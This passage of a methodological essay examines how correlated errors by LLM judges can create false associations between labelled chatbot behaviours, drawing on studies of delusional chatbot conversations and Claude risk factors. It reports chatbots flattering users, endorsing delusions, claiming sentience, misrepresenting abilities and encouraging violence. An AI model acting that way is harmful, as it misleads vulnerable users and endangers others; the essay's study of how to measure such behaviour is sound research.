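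Fine-tuning on human-labelled examples made the models keep to the original meanings 5 to 29 percentage points more often, although it also improved their ordinary accuracy. Swapping definitions is a much bigger change than moving one act out of a category, and Mishra and colleagues say they did not test new category boundaries. Larger and more recent judges may also follow definitions better. Still, a judge that has learned what people usually mean by "sycophancy" may keep flagging the endorsement of delusions after the codebook excludes it.

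An analyst can check whether the judge follows the new definition by giving it a few dozen replies that satisfy the old definition but not the new one. If the judge still flags them, a neutral label name or new examples may help. Old examples left in the prompt work against the new definition. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples in the prompt to match the swapped definitions, the models followed the new scheme much more often.

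### Exclusive categories

Making the categories exclusive seems to solve the problem, but it replaces a false positive association with a false negative one. In the last row of the table, the lift is 0, as it always is when a prompt allows only one label. The correlation for two exclusive categories with prevalences p and q follows from the prevalences alone:

phi = −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)))

This is easy to overlook for rare behaviours. In the example, phi is only −0.03. For two categories that each cover 40% of conversations, phi is −0.67, which a reader could mistake for strong evidence that one behaviour prevents the other.

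Exclusive categories also distort the counts. Delusion endorsement drops from 2,980 conversations to 1,921 because sycophancy takes precedence when both are present. Under a similar rule in the DSM, patients whose generalised anxiety occurred only during depression did not receive the anxiety diagnosis. Cramer and colleagues note that this artificially lowers the prevalence of the anxiety disorder. When they counted symptoms regardless of diagnosis, anxiety symptoms were more common than depression symptoms, although surveys usually find that depression is the more common disorder.

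*Psychiatric comorbidity: a concept in need of a theory* criticises a large Danish register study for ignoring rules that forbid some combinations of diagnoses. The study found that every mental disorder raised the risk of every other. Applying the rules would not have settled whether this was true either, because they exclude some of the combinations that the study set out to count.

Exclusivity does much less harm if it applies to acts instead of conversations. A codebook can assign each act to exactly one behaviour and still let a conversation have both behaviours when it contains a separate act of each. The third row of the table shows this case, with a lift of 1.0. The count of delusion endorsement still falls by a third, so anyone reporting results under this rule should state which behaviour the shared acts were assigned to.

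### If the overlap reflects one real problem

All these remedies make sense only if sycophancy and delusion endorsement are worth separating. They might both describe one tendency, such as a reluctance to contradict the user, and removing the shared act might then discard the best evidence of that tendency. Nick Haslam, another psychologist who replied to Cramer and colleagues, argued that two disorders can only truly occur together if they are separate conditions, and that some psychiatric disorders probably are. By the same logic, if both labels describe one tendency, their lift doesn't measure a relationship between two behaviours, and the company would do better to merge the labels.

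Associations between individual acts offer some evidence of whether sycophancy and delusion endorsement are one tendency. If they are, acts that count only as sycophancy should be associated with acts that count only as delusion endorsement about as strongly as different acts of sycophancy are with one another. Cramer and colleagues found this pattern for depression and anxiety, whose symptoms did not form separate clusters. *The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (Boschloo, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to 120 symptoms of 12 disorders in 34,653 people. The review *Mental disorders as networks of problems* reports that this larger network had no sharp boundaries between disorders. The method can find a boundary, however. The same review describes a study in which depression and complicated grief formed two distinct clusters, joined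 by only a few symptoms such as loneliness.

But its result may depend on the sample and the calculation. Fried's *new network paper on comorbidity between mood and anxiety disorders* describes a later study in which the symptoms of depression and anxiety did form "somewhat distinct clusters". That study used patients instead of a mostly healthy population. It also used partial correlations, which adjust each link for the other symptoms, instead of simple pairwise associations. An analyst of chat logs who finds a single cluster should check whether it survives a different method and holds within individual topics. A judge with a strong halo would also merge all the acts into one cluster.

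An experiment would be more convincing. A company could train its model to stop praising users excessively and giving in under pressure, without including any delusions in the training data. It could have people label the results, because a change in tone might mislead an automated judge. If the model also confirmed fewer delusions that users fear are true, sycophancy and delusion endorsement would probably have a common source, since pleasing the user can't explain those replies. If it stopped confirming only the delusions that users want confirmed, the training would have reduced sycophancy, including the replies that the codebook also labels as delusion endorsement.

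## Published co-occurrence findings and what they can show

Outsiders can test a published association only if they know how the researchers labelled the data. Moore and colleagues released their codebook, the judge's prompt and the validation results for each of their 28 codes, so their study of delusional conversations is a good one to examine first.

### Nineteen users and 28 codes

The 391,562 messages come from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Each code applies either to user messages or to chatbot messages. The judge, a Gemini model, scored one message at a time from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a code, with the three previous messages as context. Moore and colleagues set the threshold for counting a match at 7 for most codes and 9 for codes about self-harm and violence.

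The prompt has room for only one code, so the judge can't have anchored on an earlier label.

To validate the labels, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 per code. Half had been flagged by the judge and half were chosen at random. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .566 between the judge and the human majority and .613 among the humans. The judge therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another on average, but agreement varied widely between codes.

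| Code | Flags that most raters confirmed | Messages on which all three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 13 of 14 | 17 of 20 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 14 of 20 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 10 of 13 | 12 of 20 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 9 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 5 of 14 | 12 of 20 |
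| Chatbot facilitates violence | 3 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

With so few messages per code, these figures are rough. They also describe one code at a time, so they can't reveal correlated errors.

### What "7.4 times" means

Moore and colleagues write that after a user expresses romantic interest, the chatbot is 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. According to the chart's caption, both numbers are odds ratios, which for behaviours this common are much larger than the corresponding ratios of probabilities.

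Each ratio compares the odds after a romantic message with the odds in an average three-message window. If p is the share of messages with a code, the baseline probability that it appears at least once in three messages is:

1 − (1 − p)³

The appendix counts 45,086 chatbot messages with romantic interest. If the chatbot wrote half of all messages, p is 23% and the baseline is 54%. The probability cannot be 7.4 times as high as the baseline, because it would exceed 100%. An odds ratio of 7.4 would raise it from 54% to about 90%, a lift of only 1.7. For sentience, the probability would rise from 59% to 85%, a lift of 1.4. If p is instead a share of all messages, including the user's, the lifts are 2.5 for romantic interest and 2.0 for sentience.

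The baseline formula assumes that messages with a given code are scattered independently. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this is inaccurate, but argue that it probably makes the baseline too high and the association too small. They are right about clustering, because fewer windows contain a romantic message when those messages come in runs.

But the baseline also pools all 19 users, who differ greatly. One user's log contains 31% of the messages, and two users' logs contain 48%. Suppose a quarter of all messages come from the logs of users in a romance with the chatbot. In those logs, 45% of user messages and 80% of chatbot messages are romantic, compared with 1% and 4% in the other logs. Suppose also that romantic messages occur at random within each log, so the user's message has no effect on the reply. If the speakers alternate and every label is correct, the study's method would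 still give an odds ratio of 8.0.

That association would be real, but it would only show that some users had romances with the chatbot. To find out whether a romantic message makes a romantic reply more likely, an analyst would need to compute the odds ratio separately for each user. The published confidence intervals don't account for this, because they treat every occurrence of a code as a separate trial, even when thousands come from one person.

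### Which of these results the labelling could affect

Overlapping definitions can't directly create the link between user romance and chatbot romance, because one code applies only to user messages and the other only to chatbot messages.

The two outcomes overlap, however. The codebook counts a chatbot's "I love you" as a claim of sentience, and the same words can express romantic interest. Part of the 3.9 may therefore come from the same declarations of love that contribute to the 7.4. Recomputing the 3.9 without those declarations would show how much.

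Other overlaps are written into the codebook. It uses one chatbot message, which tells a user that they have "birthed the age of conscious emergence", as a positive example of both ascribing grand significance and endorsing a delusion. The code for treating the chatbot as a person repeats almost all the wording of the code for attributing sentience to it, so nearly every message with the sentience code should also have the personhood code. Yet the judge flagged 38,029 user messages for sentience and only 35,382 for personhood, so at least 2,647 were flagged for sentience but not personhood. The personhood code's extra exclusions, such as the one for playful phrasing, may explain some of these cases. The judge may also have relied more on the code's name than on its definition.

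Definitions may also help explain why users were less likely to express delusions after expressing romantic interest (odds ratio 0.4). The romance code includes role-play, while the delusion code excludes sexual role-play unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion. Differences between users could also contribute, since Moore and colleagues noticed that some users formed romances while others built science-fiction theories with a platonic partner. Correlated errors are a less likely explanation because they usually make associations more positive.

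Shared context may be a problem for all of these sequences. The judge saw three earlier messages, and the association window is also three messages long, so the user's romantic message was in view whenever the judge labelled a reply in the window. The judge might therefore flag a reply such as "I'm here, and I'm not leaving" as romantic, but not flag the same reply after a question about tax.

Often that would be correct, since people also need context to interpret a reply. The judge is instructed to base its decision on the target message and use earlier ones only to resolve ambiguity. But even a modest effect of context on its errors could create a false association. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of chatbot messages, whatever the user has written, and the judge detects 90% of cases. If its false-positive rate is normally 2% but rises to 10% when a romantic message is in view, the odds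 of at least one flag in the next two replies are 2.5 times as high as they would otherwise be. The human raters saw the same three messages of context, so if it misled them too, the validation would not reveal the problem.

The style of the conversations could cause correlated errors. In their review of disagreements, Moore and colleagues list a message about resurrecting bodies that the judge flagged for facilitating self-harm, and a playful one about blowing up fake worlds that it flagged for facilitating violence. They say it took many rounds of revision to make the judge distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Mythic language and role-play can continue for hundreds of messages, so false flags for different codes might cluster in the same stretches. The list gives only one code per message, so it doesn't show whether false flags cluster this way.

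Among the random messages, the judge flagged 30 of the 255 (12%) that most raters said did not match the code. With that false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, the labels for two unrelated codes that each occur in 10% of messages would have an odds ratio of 2.4 if their false positives had a correlation of 0.29, as in the earlier example. Such errors could account for a weak association, such as the odds ratio of 1.3 between treating the chatbot as a person and the chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, but they would have to be much more strongly correlated to produce an odds ratio of 7.4.

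### Results with one side checked

Some of the study's findings are less exposed to correlated labelling errors because one of the two variables doesn't depend on the judge alone. Two researchers read every message that the judge had flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 82 of 133 flags for violent thoughts (61.7%) and 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts (85.2%), and used only the confirmed messages. This removes the false positives but doesn't recover the messages the judge missed.

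The chatbot's responses to those messages were still labelled by machine. The chart shows that the chatbot encouraged violence after 33.3% of the violent messages and discouraged it after 16.7%. One passage in the text gives 17% for encouragement, apparently because the two figures were mixed up. More importantly, raters confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for facilitating violence, although they rarely disagreed with one another. Precision may be higher right after a user has threatened someone, but the validation doesn't show that. Only two of the 19 users had five or more confirmed violent messages, so even perfect labels would not support a general rate. People could settle what happened in these logs by reading the replies to all 82 messages.

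After messages that the judge flagged as showing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. The number of remaining messages is counted from the log without a judge, so correlated errors between two machine labels can't produce this result. The judge could still distort it by falsely flagging more messages in long conversations, and users who form romances may write more.

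Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They warn that labelling errors could substantially change their results, and recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read. They also say that their users are not a representative sample and that the associations are not evidence of causation.

### A correlation that human labels did not confirm

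Researchers who study how children learn to talk attach small recorders to children and use classifiers to count how often each type of speaker vocalises. Classifier errors can distort the associations they find, as *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2026) showed by comparing human counts with those of two classifiers, the commercial LENA and the open-source VTC, in 6,638 clips of 15 seconds.

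The correlation between the number of vocalisations by the recorded child and by other children was −0.01 in the human counts, 0.39 in VTC's counts and 0.07 in LENA's. All three sets of counts came from the same clips, so the choice of children or recordings cannot explain the difference.

The explanation that Gautheron and colleagues give is confusion between speakers. If a classifier attributes some of the recorded child's sounds to other children, a talkative spell raises both counts. Let v₁ and v₂ be the true numbers of vocalisations by the recorded child and by other children, and n₁ and n₂ the classifier's counts. Let λ₁₂ be the average number of detections credited to other children for each vocalisation by the recorded child, and define the other rates in the same way. If the true counts are unrelated and the rates are constant, their model implies:

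cov(n₁, n₂) = λ₁₁λ₁₂ var(v₁) + λ₂₁λ₂₂ var(v₂)

Both terms are positive whenever the classifier confuses the speakers. For example, if it assigns an average of 0.7 detections to the right speaker and 0.15 to the wrong one for each true instance, and both true counts vary equally, the correlation is 0.41. Random variation in the detections would lower it somewhat.

The pattern across speakers supports this explanation. Correlations were generally most inflated for the pairs of speakers that the classifiers confused most often, such as the recorded child and other children, or women and men. VTC also produced more false positives and higher correlations than LENA.

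Ordinary validation had not exposed the problem. In an earlier meta-analysis of five studies, LENA's counts of the recorded child's vocalisations explained 77% of the variation in human counts. Gautheron and colleagues point out that two measures can each be accurate, reliable and valid and still be spuriously correlated.

They recommend rerunning an analysis with a second classifier, but consider it a weak check. With both classifiers, children without siblings appeared to hear about 40% fewer vocalisations from other children than children with siblings. After a statistical correction for misclassification, the estimate was about 67% fewer, which is more plausible for families in which siblings are the main source of such speech. Both classifiers had therefore probably produced estimates that were much too low.

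The human counts have errors too. Annotators of such recordings agree only moderately, and they share some biases, such as attributing loud child sounds to the child wearing the recorder. For about a quarter of the annotated audio, they could see LENA's segmentation, which may have brought their counts closer to LENA's. That would not explain why VTC's correlation is so much higher than the annotators'.

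The comparison with chat logs is limited in three ways. A single vocalisation has one speaker, so attributing it to two is always a mistake, whereas one reply can contain both flattery and delusion endorsement. Who spoke is also a matter of fact, while people can reasonably disagree about what counts as flattery. Finally, each speech classifier handles all four types of speaker together, which is closer to a joint prompt than to the separate prompts that Moore and colleagues used. The speech data show that a classifier's labels can produce a moderate correlation where people find none, but they don't show how large the error would be in chat logs.

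### Risk factors in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues report associations from a much broader sample, 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for distorting beliefs, value judgements and actions, as well as four "amplifying factors": authority projection (treating the assistant as a superior authority), emotional attachment, reliance on the assistant, and the user's vulnerability. The more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation had a moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues see this as support for monitoring the factors as signs of elevated risk.

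Here the same model rated both sides of the association, and it rated whole conversations, so halo could have raised several ratings at once.

The definitions are also similar. A user has a severe potential for action distortion if they outsource many decisions to the assistant, and moderate reliance if they route many problems through it. The published summaries of typical conversations give "tell me what to do" as an example of authority projection, reliance and value judgement distortion. So one request can count as evidence for both a risk factor and the outcome that factor is supposed to predict. Vulnerability overlaps less with the outcomes, because its definition concerns the user's circumstances, such as an acute crisis, rather than what the user asks of the assistant.

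Sharma and colleagues mention that a judgement about someone's character may count as a distortion of beliefs or of values, depending on how close it is to a question of right and wrong. They also mention that the authority rating mistakenly picked up conversations with the roles reversed, in which users made the assistant call them "Master". If the judge also tended to overrate the potential for distortion in such role-play, the errors in the two ratings would be correlated.

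The initial screen is a smaller concern, although it may well have kept a larger share of the conversations with several warning signs. If it kept 90% of the conversations with one of two rare, unrelated behaviours and 99% of those with both, the lift would rise only from 1 to 1.2.

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the study found that those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The model rated the distortion but users gave the thumbs-up, so halo can't explain the result by itself. However, the summaries of action distortion describe users who accept a draft with words like "perfect". If the judge treats such words as evidence of distortion, it will flag more conversations with satisfied users, who are also more likely to click thumbs-up.

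### Relabelling and negative controls

A reader with access to chat logs can test many of these possibilities without a large human-labelled sample. Moore and colleagues don't plan to release their logs in full, but anyone can apply their published codes and prompt to other conversations.

For studies that used a joint prompt, the cheapest test is to relabel conversations that already have one of the two flags. In the earlier example of anchoring, 578 of the 1,890 conversations with a flattery flag also had a delusion flag, or about 61 in a random 200. The analyst can ask about delusion endorsement again in those 200, once before flattery in the joint prompt and once in a prompt of its own. Idealised results would look like this:

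| Source of the overlap | Delusion asked second | Delusion asked first | Delusion asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the flattery label | 61 | 4 | 4 |
| Halo caused by the joint prompt | 61 | 61 | 4 |
| Misleading text or real co-occurrence | 61 | 61 | 61 |

Real results will fall between these rows because several causes can operate together. Shuffling the order of the labels across the dataset helps detect anchoring but doesn't remove it, so the lift stays too high in both orders.

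Studies that use separate prompts, as Moore and colleagues did, need a test of context instead. An analyst could take a few hundred chatbot replies that people consider unromantic and have the judge label each one twice, once after its own neutral context and once after three romantic messages from another user's log. If the replies get many more romance flags after the romantic messages, the context is affecting the labels. People should read the replies whose label changed, because a reply such as "Of course I do" does mean something different after a declaration of love.

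Analysts can also include a pair of behaviours that they know to be unrelated, which epidemiologists call a negative control. They can ensure that the pair is unrelated by assigning one of the behaviours at random. For example, they could toss a coin for each of 20,000 conversations and, on heads, insert a sentence in which the assistant falsely claims to have saved a file to the user's computer. Because the coin toss decides where the sentence goes, its placement is unrelated to how much the assistant flatters the user. If the judge flags flattery in 190 of the 10,000 unchanged conversations but in 380 of the 10,000 altered ones, the false claim is affecting its flattery labels.

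This test detects errors that depend on whether another behaviour is present. The analyst can look for false positives that coincide by having the judge also check for a behaviour that the logs cannot contain, such as mocking the user's photo in logs without photos, so that every flag for it is false. Suppose the judge raises 200 such flags in 100,000 conversations, and 4% of the conversations are flagged for flattery. By chance, 8 of the 200 would fall in conversations flagged for flattery. If 60 do, the lift is 7.5, and labelling errors must have produced all of the excess.

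A control is useful only if the judge sometimes flags it by mistake. If the judge hardly ever flags mocked photos, the analyst learns almost nothing about how it handles flattery and delusions. The analyst can't subtract even a good control's lift from the lift of another pair, because the judge makes different mistakes on different behaviours. Several controls that resemble the behaviours of interest in tone and frequency are therefore better than one. If some of them reach a lift of 5, a lift of 4 between flattery and delusion endorsement is no reason to believe that the two are connected.

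## Correcting the table with known error rates

An analyst who knows a judge's error rates can try to correct its results. Correcting the rate of a single behaviour takes one line of algebra, but to correct the association between two behaviours, the analyst also needs to know how often the judge's errors on them coincide. A correction that ignores this can give a less accurate estimate of the association than the uncorrected labels do.

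### Correcting one prevalence

The flagged rate, meaning the share of conversations that the judge flags, combines true and false flags. If θ is the true prevalence:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving this for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for language-model judges, gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

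θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is J from the earlier decomposition. In the example with two unrelated behaviours, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.89% of conversations for each behaviour. The formula gives 0.0089 / 0.89, or 1%, which is the true prevalence.

For rare behaviours, the numerator is a small difference between two numbers, so a slight error in the specificity can change the result a lot. Using a specificity of 98.5% instead of 99% would reduce the corrected count from 1,000 conversations to 441. The result can even be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items that language models recommended were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected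 rates were negative.

Some researchers replace negative results with zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. Humans had labelled 94 of 164 pairs as dissimilar, and the model wrongly called 3 of those similar, a specificity of 96.8%. The correction therefore turned any flagged rate below 3.2% into zero. A judge with that specificity would be useless for measuring behaviours that occur in 1% of conversations unless the specificity were known very precisely.

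A separate problem is that dividing by a small J makes the correction unstable and can sharply widen the confidence interval (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects. With that judge, a flagged rate of 10% would imply a true rate of anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and specificity. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the prevalence.

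### The matrix for two behaviours

With two behaviours, a conversation has one of four true states and receives one of four pairs of machine labels. The misclassification matrix gives the probability of each pair of labels for each true state. In the version of the example where some false positives coincide, it looks like this:

| Machine labels | Truth: both behaviours | Truth: flattery only | Truth: delusion endorsement only | Truth: neither |
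|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flags | 81% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Flattery flag only | 9% | 89.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Delusion flag only | 9% | 0.1% | 89.1% | 0.7% |
| No flag | 1% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 98.3% |

Each column adds up to 100%. The second column, for instance, describes conversations with flattery but no delusion endorsement. The judge correctly flags flattery in 90% of them and wrongly flags delusion endorsement in 1%, so 0.9% get both flags.

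If M is this matrix, t the list of the four true cells and m the list of the four observed ones, then:

m = M × t, and therefore t = M⁻¹ × m

The inverse matrix, M⁻¹, undoes the effect of M. In the example, applying it to the machine labels corrects the count of conversations with both behaviours from 320 to the true value of 10.

An inverse doesn't always exist. For independent, nondifferential errors, *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* (Tang, Lyles and colleagues, 2013) gives the condition that J must be above zero for both labels. In practice, the correction becomes unreliable while J is still well above zero, because it divides the excess overlap by the product of the two J values. If both are 0.2, it multiplies the excess by 25, including any part due to chance.

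Negative cells can appear even with a good judge. If the errors in the example were independent and the analyst knew every entry of the matrix, the corrected overlap would still be negative about 8% of the time by chance. The judge would give both flags to 36 conversations on average, and any count below 28 would make the overlap negative. A negative cell may also mean that the matrix is wrong, so replacing it with zero can hide evidence of a mistake.

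### Treating shared errors as independent

Most validation studies report a sensitivity and a specificity for each label, but no joint error rates for the two labels. Filling in the matrix by multiplying the separate rates assumes that the errors are independent. Doing so here would leave three of the four columns above unchanged, but in the last one it would lower the probability of both flags from 0.3% to 0.01%.

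That one column is enough to ruin the correction:

| | Machine labels | Corrected, assuming independent errors | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours | 320 | 369 | 10 |
| Flattery only | 1,570 | 631 | 990 |
| Delusion endorsement only | 1,570 | 631 | 990 |
| Neither | 96,540 | 98,369 | 98,010 |
| Lift | 9.0 | 37 | 1.0 |
| Odds ratio | 12.5 | 91 | 1.0 |

The correction magnifies a false association. The machine labels overlap in 284 more conversations than expected by chance, and shared errors produced all of that excess. The correction assumes that errors weakened a real association, so it divides the excess by 0.89², which raises it to 359. It also removes the false positives from the two totals, which lowers the overlap expected by chance from 36 to 10. This second step accounts for most of the rise in lift.

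Both corrected prevalences are exactly right, at 1,000 conversations each. An analyst who checked them against a human-labelled sample would find nothing wrong.

Tang and colleagues found the same kind of failure in medical data. In a study of women with HIV or at risk of it, 916 participants had both a cheap and an accurate test for bacterial vaginosis and for trichomoniasis. The accurate tests gave an odds ratio of 3.13 between the two conditions, and the cheap ones gave 4.65. The researchers then treated only a random quarter of the women as having accurate results, and used those 229 to correct the rest.

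| Assumption about the errors | Corrected odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Independent and nondifferential | 4.84 |
| Independent, possibly differential | 3.48 |
| Possibly correlated and differential | 3.24 |

The simplest correction did slightly worse than no correction. Allowing differential errors produced most of the improvement and allowing correlated errors produced a smaller part, although the data favoured the model with both. These are single estimates with wide margins of error, and the 95% interval for the most general model ran from 1.14 to 5.35.

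Tang and colleagues give firmer evidence because they averaged their simulation results across 500 artificial datasets. In one setting with correlated and differential errors, the true odds ratio was about 6. The uncorrected data typically gave 7.2, and the correction that assumed independent, nondifferential errors gave 13.

### Why machine labels cannot supply the matrix

The analyst could not work out which correction to use by collecting more machine labels. The four observed cells must add up to the total, so they provide only three independent numbers. The true cells likewise contribute three unknowns, and the matrix adds twelve more, three for each column. Three numbers can't determine fifteen unknowns, however many conversations are labelled.

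Validating each label separately is not enough to determine the true overlap. If the errors are nondifferential, the two sensitivities and specificities determine both prevalences, but how often the judge gives both flags remains unknown in each column. In the example, the machine labels and known error rates are compatible with any true overlap from 0 to 400 conversations, and so with any true lift from 0 to 40.

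Latent class models are meant to work without human labels. They treat the true state as hidden and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several judges. Three judges on each behaviour can produce 64 patterns of flags, which is enough to estimate the four true cells and every judge's error rates. But the basic model assumes that all six flags are independent once the true state is known, which is hard to defend given the earlier evidence that judges repeat each other's mistakes.

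In the extreme case, three judges always give identical answers on each behaviour, including the wrong ones. The model would then estimate an error rate of zero for every judge and a prevalence of 1.89% for each behaviour, and the false lift of 9.0 would remain.

More elaborate versions allow correlated errors, for instance by adding a hidden trait for conversations that are hard to judge. The analyst then has to choose the form of the correlation, and different choices can fit the same flags about equally well while implying different true overlaps. Using human annotators instead of the judges would not remove the problem. Gautheron and colleagues considered such models for their speech recordings and noted that people tend to share biases too, which limits how much can be inferred from their agreement.

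### Estimating the joint errors from human labels

The analyst needs a sample of conversations that humans have labelled for both behaviours. Each conversation then has a true state and a pair of machine labels, so the analyst can estimate every entry in the matrix, including how often both machine labels are false positives.

Plugging these estimates straight into the inverse is risky. Suppose the sample contains 2,000 conversations with neither behaviour. We would expect the judge to give both flags to about 6 of them. If the actual number is 5, the corrected overlap in the full log is 72 conversations and the lift is 7.2. If it is 7, the corrected overlap is −52. Even these results assume that the analyst knows each label's own error rates exactly. Tang and colleagues also got negative probabilities in some simulations when they inserted simple estimates from the sample into the matrix.

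The alternative, called the inverse matrix method, doesn't invert a matrix. It uses predictive values, the probabilities of each true state given the machine labels, instead of the probabilities of the labels given the true state. In the example, 2.5% of the conversations with both flags contain both behaviours, as do about 0.06% of those with one flag and 0.0001% of those with none. Multiplying each share by the size of its group and adding the results gives 10 conversations with both behaviours. No cell can become negative, because every term is a count multiplied by a probability. But predictive values depend on how common the behaviours are, so they don't carry over to a log with different prevalences.

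Maximum likelihood can use the whole dataset in one step, by finding the values of the true cells and error rates that make both the human-labelled sample and the remaining machine labels most probable. Tang and colleagues recommend this approach, and they consider the most general error model the safest choice when the sample is large enough. In their simulations, that model lost little precision even when the errors were independent.

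But a correct matrix doesn't make poor labels informative. Using the counts that Tang and colleagues published, one can calculate an odds ratio of 3.28 from the 229 women with accurate results alone. Its standard error is almost the same as that of the full correction, so the cheap tests on the other 687 women added almost no information.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, therefore advise researchers to check whether human-labelled data would be enough before they build a classifier. Their correction, maximum likelihood adjustment, is meant for regressions that use machine labels. For each text without a human label, it weights every possible true label by its likelihood given the machine label and other known features of the text. With two behaviours, each conversation has four possible combinations of true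 labels. Leaving correlated errors out of the likelihood would cause the same problem as leaving them out of the matrix.

Penning de Vries and colleagues' weighting method also adjusts for common causes, such as the topic of a conversation. It weights the flagged cases so that their weighted average in each group equals the true risk, after allowing for confounding and errors in both variables. In their heart attack data with artificial errors, the method recovered the original odds ratio when about 30% of patients had accurate records. The researchers used expected counts, which have no chance variation, so this result confirms the algebra but is little evidence of how well the method performs.

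In their simulations, the method did well with 10,000 people, but with 1,000 it was considerably biased in several scenarios. It also did worse when the outcome was rare (3% to 8%) than when it was more common, and undesired behaviours in chat logs are often rarer still. Penning de Vries and colleagues also warn that the correction needs additional assumptions if each person has accurate data on only one of the two variables. An analyst with two separate validation samples, one for flattery and one for delusion endorsement, would need those assumptions.

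### A Bayesian correction of speech counts

Gautheron and colleagues built a correction for the recordings in which VTC and LENA had confused speakers. It combines a model of how much children and adults talk with a model of how often each classifier misses a vocalisation or attributes it to the wrong speaker. The first model uses the classifiers' counts from roughly 11,200 hours of audio, and the second uses human annotations of about 28 hours. Because the true counts are unknown, the method estimates a range of plausible values for them and carries this uncertainty into the final results.

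The correction worked well for simple quantities. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement with human-based estimates of how much women spoke rose from 0.15 to 0.85 for VTC and from 0.02 to 0.81 for LENA. The correction also helped when only one of the two variables in an association came from the classifier. Before it was applied, LENA's counts suggested that children with siblings hear less adult speech, while VTC's were compatible with no difference. Afterwards, both indicated a reduction of about 20%.

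The correction helped much less when the classifier had measured both variables. It widened the uncertainty but barely changed the association between how much adults and children talk in the same recording, and the two classifiers still gave different results. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that such correlations are the hardest to separate from classification errors, particularly when the true effect is about as large as the rate of confusion. They also infer that the classifiers differ in ways the error model leaves out.

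An association between two machine-labelled behaviours is of this harder type because both labels come from the same judge. A variable measured without the judge, such as conversation length, may help the model separate errors from real differences, but the two labels alone cannot.

### Error rates from another period or model

Analysts may reuse error rates from an earlier study because human labelling is expensive, but the correction will be less accurate if those rates have changed. Suppose the judge had 99% specificity last year but now has 98.5% because users do more role-play. If flattery and delusion endorsement still occur in 1,000 conversations each, using the old rate would give a corrected count of 1,556 for each, instead of 1,000. With independent errors and a true lift of 10, the corrected lift would be 4.7, which is still closer to the truth than the uncorrected lift of 2.2.

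A change in the other direction can make the corrected prevalence negative. If specificity had risen to 99.5%, a behaviour present in 0.1% of conversations would get about 590 flags, but the correction would still subtract the roughly 1,000 false flags expected at the old rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that error rates can in principle be reused to compare two chatbots, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both chatbots' text. The rates could easily differ for a new chatbot that uses more exclamation marks and compliments. The correlation between errors can also change, even if each label's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

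A correction is also unreliable if the error rates were measured on a different unit from the table's counts. *Catching One in Five* presents its corrected figures only as rough illustrations because they combine a sensitivity measured on patterns of defects with a flagged rate measured on single turns.

Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014), in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, tested borrowed error rates on data from 8,123 American women who had reported their height and weight before staff measured them. The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 with measured obesity and 5.53 with self-reported obesity. The researchers corrected the self-reported figure using sensitivities and specificities from five published studies, under four assumptions about the errors. The results ranged from 6.39 to 9.37, and only the lowest was closer to 6.06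 than the uncorrected figure was.

Johnson and colleagues used published error rates that were reasonable but did not fit the women in their study. Most of the published studies put the sensitivity of self-reported obesity near 90%, but in these women it was 92% among those with diabetes and 83% among the rest. Drawing the rates at random from a plausible range 10,000 times did not help, because the ranges were based on the same wrong assumptions. In one simulated scenario, 56% of the draws produced a negative odds ratio. Johnson and colleagues left such draws out of the summary, although a share that large is a strong sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

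### How much error correlation would explain the finding

Without human labels for both behaviours, an analyst can turn the question round and calculate how strongly the errors would have to be correlated to produce the whole association. Let p and q be the corrected prevalences, and assume that the errors are nondifferential and correlated only in conversations with neither behaviour. The required correlation is:

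ρ* = cov(A′, B′) / ((1 − p)(1 − q) × √(Sp_A(1 − Sp_A) × Sp_B(1 − Sp_B)))

Sp_A and Sp_B are the two specificities. The numerator is the excess overlap as a share of all conversations, and the denominator is the excess that a correlation of 1 would produce.

For the example with a lift of 9.0, ρ* is 0.29. For the first section's table, with a lift of 4, it is 0.32. The analyst can also report the corrected overlap for a range of assumed correlations. In the example, where the truth is 10 conversations, this gives:

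| Assumed correlation between false positives | Corrected overlap | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 369 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 246 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 124 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 62 | 6.2 |
| 0.29 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 0.35 | −60 | impossible |

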